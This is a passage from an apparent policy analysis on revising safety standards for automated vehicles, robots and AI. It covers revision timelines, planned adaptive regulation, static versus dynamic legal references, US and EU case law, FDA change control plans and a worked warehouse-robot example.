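The two self-driving texts could also come to differ. The forum changes UN Regulations by qualified majority but global technical regulations by consensus, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). A single country could therefore keep an improved requirement out of the global text even if manufacturers already had to meet it under Regulation No. 185.

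### How long an ordinary revision takes

ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from first proposal to publication. European standards take about as long. ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, so a committee that waits for that review before starting a revision can leave a poor test in place for eight years. Several other formats are quicker.

| Format | Who has to agree | Usual time | What happens next |
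|---|---|---|---|
| ISO or European standard | National standards bodies, after a public enquiry | About three years | Review at least every five years |
| ISO technical specification | Members of the technical committee | Often shorter, without the full enquiry | Review after three years |
| ISO publicly available specification | Members of the technical committee | Often shorter again | Expires after six years at most |
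| ISO or CEN workshop agreement | The people who attend the workshop | About a year or less | Expires after six years at most |
| A regulator's guidance | The regulator | Weeks or months, plus any consultation | The regulator can change it at any time |

The faster formats are faster because they involve fewer people. Thirty engineers at a workshop can agree on a new test for AI agents within months, but the result may reflect only the views of companies that could afford to send someone. A law should therefore give such a document less weight than a full standard. A regulator could accept it as good evidence in a safety case without presuming that a product that passes the test is safe.

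Committees can also divide their material by how quickly it changes. UL 4600's prompts about sensors, hazards and independent assessment may stay useful for many years, so they belong in a full standard. A list of current attacks on language models might stay current for only six months. If the list is a separate document, the committee can replace it without reopening the full standard.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up full standards instead, by letting six delayed drafts on high-risk AI skip their final vote. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission will also carry out its legal assessment before the enquiry rather than at the end. The second change looks better because it moves a check earlier rather than removing one.

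### Planned adaptive regulation

Regulators often change a rule only after a visible failure. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), for example, reports that in July 2026 the American government was responding to mishaps by developing new requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road. Under planned adaptive regulation, lawmakers try to learn sooner by committing in advance to reconsider a rule and arranging for someone to gather new evidence before they do. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a 2016 conference about the idea, which included a session on autonomous cars.

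In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for examples of planned adaptation among 32 US federal initiatives that supposedly revised existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Only five met both of the paper's requirements, which were a prior commitment to a fresh review and a systematic effort to find new facts for it.

More than half of the 32 failed an earlier check because the team couldn't confirm that the agency had carried out the plan or that the plan involved substantive changes to rules. Six of these were promises to review an agency's rules every two, three or five years. A few other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence about their effects. Several gathered evidence but didn't use it to change rules. For example, NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, studied how well its past rules had worked, but the staff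 the team interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used these studies to adjust a rule.

Air pollution is the most developed of the five examples. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years. Congress also funded a ten-year research programme on fine particles, timed to inform the reviews. The first particle standard covered all suspended dust and smoke. As studies linked the harm to smaller particles, the agency changed the standard to cover only particles under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The reviews therefore changed both what the agency measured and how much it allowed.

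The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. Still, it completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others. A statutory deadline that outsiders can enforce in court seems to have worked better than the voluntary promises.

Aviation has no timetable for revising its rules. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident and recommends changes to the regulator. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors on DC-10 aircraft failed in flight and critics accused the regulator, among others, of resisting the board's advice. By the time of the survey, the board had issued over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities had carried out more than 80 percent. The survey's other three examples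 were drug safety, nutrition guidelines for people, and nutrition guidelines for animals.

All five separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. None of the agencies had championed the idea. McCray and colleagues suggest understandable reasons, such as tight budgets, a fear of looking indecisive, and doubts about whether it is fair to enforce a rule that may soon change. They also argue that scheduling a review leads to new evidence, because researchers and funders have little reason to study a question that the regulator regards as closed.

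The survey was exploratory, covered only one country, and relied partly on informal enquiries. It shows that planned adaptation is possible but rare, and doesn't establish how much the five programmes improved safety. None of the programmes has dealt with a technology that changes as fast as AI, for which a five-year cycle would be far too slow.

The survey does help in judging newer laws. California's SB 53 schedules a yearly review of its definitions but has no research programme to support it. H.R. 7390, the American bill on self-driving vehicles, would require a report within four years recommending any new standards needed, again without money for studies. A stronger review provision for AI would set a review date, fund an independent body to test which evidence had predicted real failures, and let outsiders sue the regulator if it missed the date.

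### Static and dynamic references

Whether a revised standard changes the law depends on how the law refers to it. A static reference points to one dated edition, such as ISO 3691-4:2020. If ISO publishes a new edition, the old one still applies until a legislator or regulator changes the reference. A dynamic reference points to the standard as revised from time to time, so the committee's new edition changes the legal requirement by itself.

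Static references make clear exactly what the law requires, but they can stay in force far too long. American workplace rules still required forklift trucks to meet a 1969 design standard when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed replacing it in 2022. OSHA generally does not penalise an employer that follows a newer standard giving workers at least equal protection, but the published rule remains misleading.

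Dynamic references solve that problem but create a worse one. After Parliament votes on a text, a committee outside government can replace it with one that Parliament might have rejected. Developers would also have to follow the committee's work closely to know what the law will require next year.

EU product law uses a variation on the static reference. The Commission cites a particular edition of a harmonised standard in the Official Journal. A new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it too, usually with a date on which the old edition stops giving that presumption. During the change from one edition to the next, a manufacturer can still show by other means that its product meets the legal requirements.

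### Limits on letting a private body change the law

American courts limit the power Congress can give private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. It called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the rule-makers' interests often conflicted with those of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a scheme in which industry boards proposed coal prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

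Courts applied the same distinction in a recent dispute about horse racing. Congress had let a private authority write national safety rules, which the Federal Trade Commission could reject only if they were inconsistent with the statute. A federal appeals court held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules itself, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy program in which a private company prepares the financial projections, because the federal agency makes the final decision.

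A standards body can therefore draft the technical text of an American law on AI, but a dynamic reference to future editions of its standard would invite a constitutional challenge. Federal agencies can't use dynamic references in their regulations. Incorporation by reference lets an agency adopt an outside document without reprinting it, but the Office of the Federal Register approves only one particular edition, which doesn't include later revisions.

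European law reached a similar result in a different way. In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a builder had used crushed stone containing pyrite under a youth centre in Dublin, and the pyrite swelled and damaged the building. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU Court of Justice could interpret a document that a private body had written.

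The Court said that it could interpret the standard because the standard forms part of EU law. The Commission had requested the standard, supervised its development and published its reference, and compliance gave products a legal advantage. But the Court did not make the standard compulsory. It also held that the presumption that came with compliance did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract, which the Irish courts still had to decide.

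If standards are part of the law, people should be able to read them. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel, and the Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people may need a standard to check whether a product meets the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards. An American appeals court ruled in 2023 that it is fair use for a non-profit group to post standards that federal law incorporates.

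These rulings affect revisions as well as first editions. A worker hit by a robot needs to know which edition applied that day and what it required. If the only copy costs hundreds of euros, or the standards body has withdrawn the old edition from sale, the worker may be unable to find out. A law that refers to a standard should therefore guarantee free access to every edition that still has legal effect. Standards bodies object that they rely on sales, so governments may have to pay for this access.

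The Court's approach in *James Elliott* slows the process by which revised standards take legal effect. The Commission has to take responsibility for a text that becomes part of EU law, so its officials have a reason to check each edition carefully and refuse to cite it if they find a mismatch.

### A deadline for the regulator's decision

H.R. 7390, US Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), offers a compromise between the two kinds of reference. The bill takes its definitions of driving automation from J3016, a standard by the engineering society SAE International that sorts automated vehicles into levels. It names the April 2021 edition.

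These definitions determine who has to write a safety case. The duty starts at Level 3, where the car drives itself but may prompt a person to take over. If SAE moved a popular system down to Level 2 and the law adopted the change automatically, the system's maker would no longer need a safety case.

Suppose SAE publishes a revised definition on 1 March 2028. The Secretary of Transportation, acting through NHTSA, has to publish a notice of the change and decide within 120 days, by 29 June, whether to revise the legal definition. If the Secretary decides not to revise it, the Secretary notifies SAE and the old definition stays in force. An SAE committee can therefore start the process but can't change anyone's legal duties by itself.

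The deadline prevents the regulator from ignoring a revision for fifty years, and the default lets manufacturers know what applies in the meantime. The bill doesn't expressly cover a missed deadline, but the 2021 definitions would presumably continue to apply because the bill requires the Secretary to use them.

The drafting has some weaknesses. The Secretary must also review how clear and objective each new definition is, but has 180 days to publish the review. In the example, it could appear on 28 August, two months after the decision it should inform. The Secretary doesn't have to give the public reasons for rejecting a revision, and the clause provides no transition period for a manufacturer whose system changes level. Lawmakers could fix these problems by requiring the Secretary to publish the review before deciding, give public reasons for the decision and set a start date for any change.

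The same method could work for tests of AI models, although 120 days is short for judging a complicated test. A regulator could do it in that time if its staff followed the committee's work from the beginning.

### Products already in use

Manufacturers need time to adapt when they have to redesign sensors and retool factories, and lawmakers usually give it to them. In November 2026, a UN working group on automatic emergency braking agreed to prioritize testing whether cars detect pedestrians at night. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the new requirements would take effect in September 2028, with a transition until 2030 or 2031.

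Many laws also exempt products already on the market from new requirements. In the United States, a car generally has to meet the safety standards in force when it was made, and the EU AI Act exempts many older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. These exemptions make sense for hardware, because recalling every warehouse robot to fit a better camera might cost more than it is worth, but they make less sense for software that a developer can update remotely in an afternoon.

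A duty to recheck the safety case is a better rule for AI. When a new edition of a standard appears, the developer would have to ask whether the reason for the revision also applies to its existing product. If the committee only changed the format of a test report, the developer could record that and do nothing more. If the committee acted because robots had hit kneeling workers, every developer would have to check its product for that danger within a short period, even if the product didn't yet have to meet the new edition.

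A developer's own changes to its system raise the same problem. H.R. 7390 would direct NHTSA to issue a safety standard requiring a safety case for each "version" of an automated driving system, but the bill's definitions don't include that word. A manufacturer that released weekly updates would have to complete 52 safety cases a year if every update counted as a version. If only major releases counted, it could avoid a new safety case by splitting a major change into several small ones.

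#### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise method for medical devices. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and two years later the agency published final guidance on using them for AI. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

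In an invented example, a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan lets it retrain the software on images from new hospitals. Each new version must find at least 92 percent of fractures in a fixed set of 2,000 images that the company never uses for training, and must do at least as well as the previous version on every age group. Under the plan, the company can't release a version that scores 94 percent overall but does worse than the previous one on children. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it must submit a new application.

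The regulator does its work earlier, when it can consider the limits without the pressure of a finished product. A safety case for a warehouse robot could include a similar plan for its vision software, with fixed trials and a minimum detection distance. The main weakness is that the test becomes less reliable with repeated use. After thirty versions, the company may have learned to pass the test on those 2,000 images without improving the software, so the plan should require new images periodically.

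The Netherlands proposed a looser arrangement to a UN group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes, so model updates would not need to be approved again. An FDA plan authorises particular changes that must pass particular tests, whereas the Dutch proposal would rely on the quality of the company's processes. A regulator that adopted it would therefore need strong monitoring after release.

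Neither method suits changes that nobody can describe beforehand. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. A frontier developer could plausibly write a change plan for a new safety filter or a faster version of the same model, but not for a new model whose abilities it will discover only after training.

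### The warehouse robot under three kinds of reference

Suppose the committee in the earlier example publishes its new edition on 1 March 2029. The new edition requires a robot's camera to detect both standing and kneeling people by the time they are 4 metres away. The slow robot detects standing people at that distance but kneeling people only at 2 metres. Its maker has 500 robots in use and another 100 in the factory.

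Under a static reference, the law still requires the 2026 edition, whose tests cover only standing people. The maker can keep selling its robots until the regulator amends the rule, even if those robots keep hitting kneeling workers. A competitor's robot designed for the new edition must also pass the old tests.

Under a dynamic reference, the 100 robots in the factory become illegal to sell on 1 March. If the law also covers robots in use, employers have to switch off the other 500. The maker might have a good argument that the robots are safe. A kneeling worker isn't walking toward the robot, which needs only 0.7 metres to stop, so detection at 2 metres leaves a wide margin. Even if the worker starts to stand up, the robot will already be braking. But the maker can't use that argument if the standard itself is compulsory.

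In the third version, the law imposes a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk, and meeting a cited edition creates a presumption of conformity. The regulator examines the new edition for six months and cites it on 1 September 2029. Meeting the old edition still creates the presumption for new robots until 1 September 2031, but every maker has 90 days from the citation to check whether its safety case addresses the danger to kneeling workers.

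| | Static reference | Dynamic reference | Presumption with a transition period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on 1 March 2029 | None | The maker has to stop selling the robot | None |
| Who makes the new edition count in law | The regulator, by amending the rule | The committee | The regulator, by citing it |
| Robots already in use | Continue as before | May have to stop at once | Continue, if the safety case still holds |
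| Can the maker argue that 2 metres is enough? | It doesn't need to | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | An outdated test can last for decades | Sudden changes that no public body has reviewed | Two editions count at the same time |

The maker of the slow robot would probably send the regulator a few pages on stopping distances and the results of new trials with kneeling people. The maker of the fast robot, which needs 4.4 metres to stop, would have to reduce the robot's speed or improve its camera within the 90 days if the camera also detected kneeling people only at 2 metres. This would apply even though the old edition still gave the maker's new robots a presumption of conformity, because the presumption doesn't excuse a danger that the maker now knows about.

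This third version takes more work to run, because the regulator has to examine every edition and some makers will write safety cases that need review. It also relies on the regulator to act promptly, and a deadline like the one in H.R. 7390 would help with that.

### Protecting revisions from pressure

A committee might delete the kneeling test because most makers fail it. Governments may also want weaker standards to help their own AI companies or to attract investment. The regulator's review protects against a committee that weakens a standard under pressure, provided that the old edition stays in force until the regulator has published the evidence for the change. The law shouldn't ban relaxation altogether, since the EPA loosened some limits for good reasons. If the regulator is also under pressure, the best protection is probably to give outsiders a right to challenge decisions that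 ignore the published evidence.

Industry capture is harder to prevent because the companies that build AI systems also employ many of the people who understand them. Excluding those people would produce worse standards. McCray and colleagues' examples suggest keeping them on the drafting committee but having another body assess the evidence. When American agencies pay the National Academies, an independent scientific institution, to review nutrition guidelines, they can't choose the panel's members or approve its draft report. An AI evidence panel could work on the same terms and publish a list of tests that failed to predict real incidents. The drafting committee would have to respond to each item on the list in the next edition of the standard.

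Frequent revision burdens both developers and reviewers. McCray and colleagues speculate that companies may prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing and upsets their plans. Small developers would suffer most, because they can't afford staff to follow every draft. Reviewers would struggle to compare safety cases written for different editions of a standard.

In 2014, the UN vehicle forum considered a proposal, recorded on GlobalAutoRegs, for major amendments to take effect on a common date, such as 1 September, with only one new series of amendments allowed each year. An AI regulator could likewise set fixed dates for ordinary revisions, perhaps two a year. Developers would then know when to recheck their safety cases, and committees would have a deadline.

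The regulator can't always wait for the September revision. If researchers publish an attack in October that gets past most models' safeguards, the regulator needs to act within days. The law could let it issue an urgent notice requiring developers to address the new attack in their safety cases by a set date, without prescribing a particular defence. Each notice could expire after a year unless the regulator had consulted on it and confirmed it, so that notices don't become a second, less careful way of writing standards.
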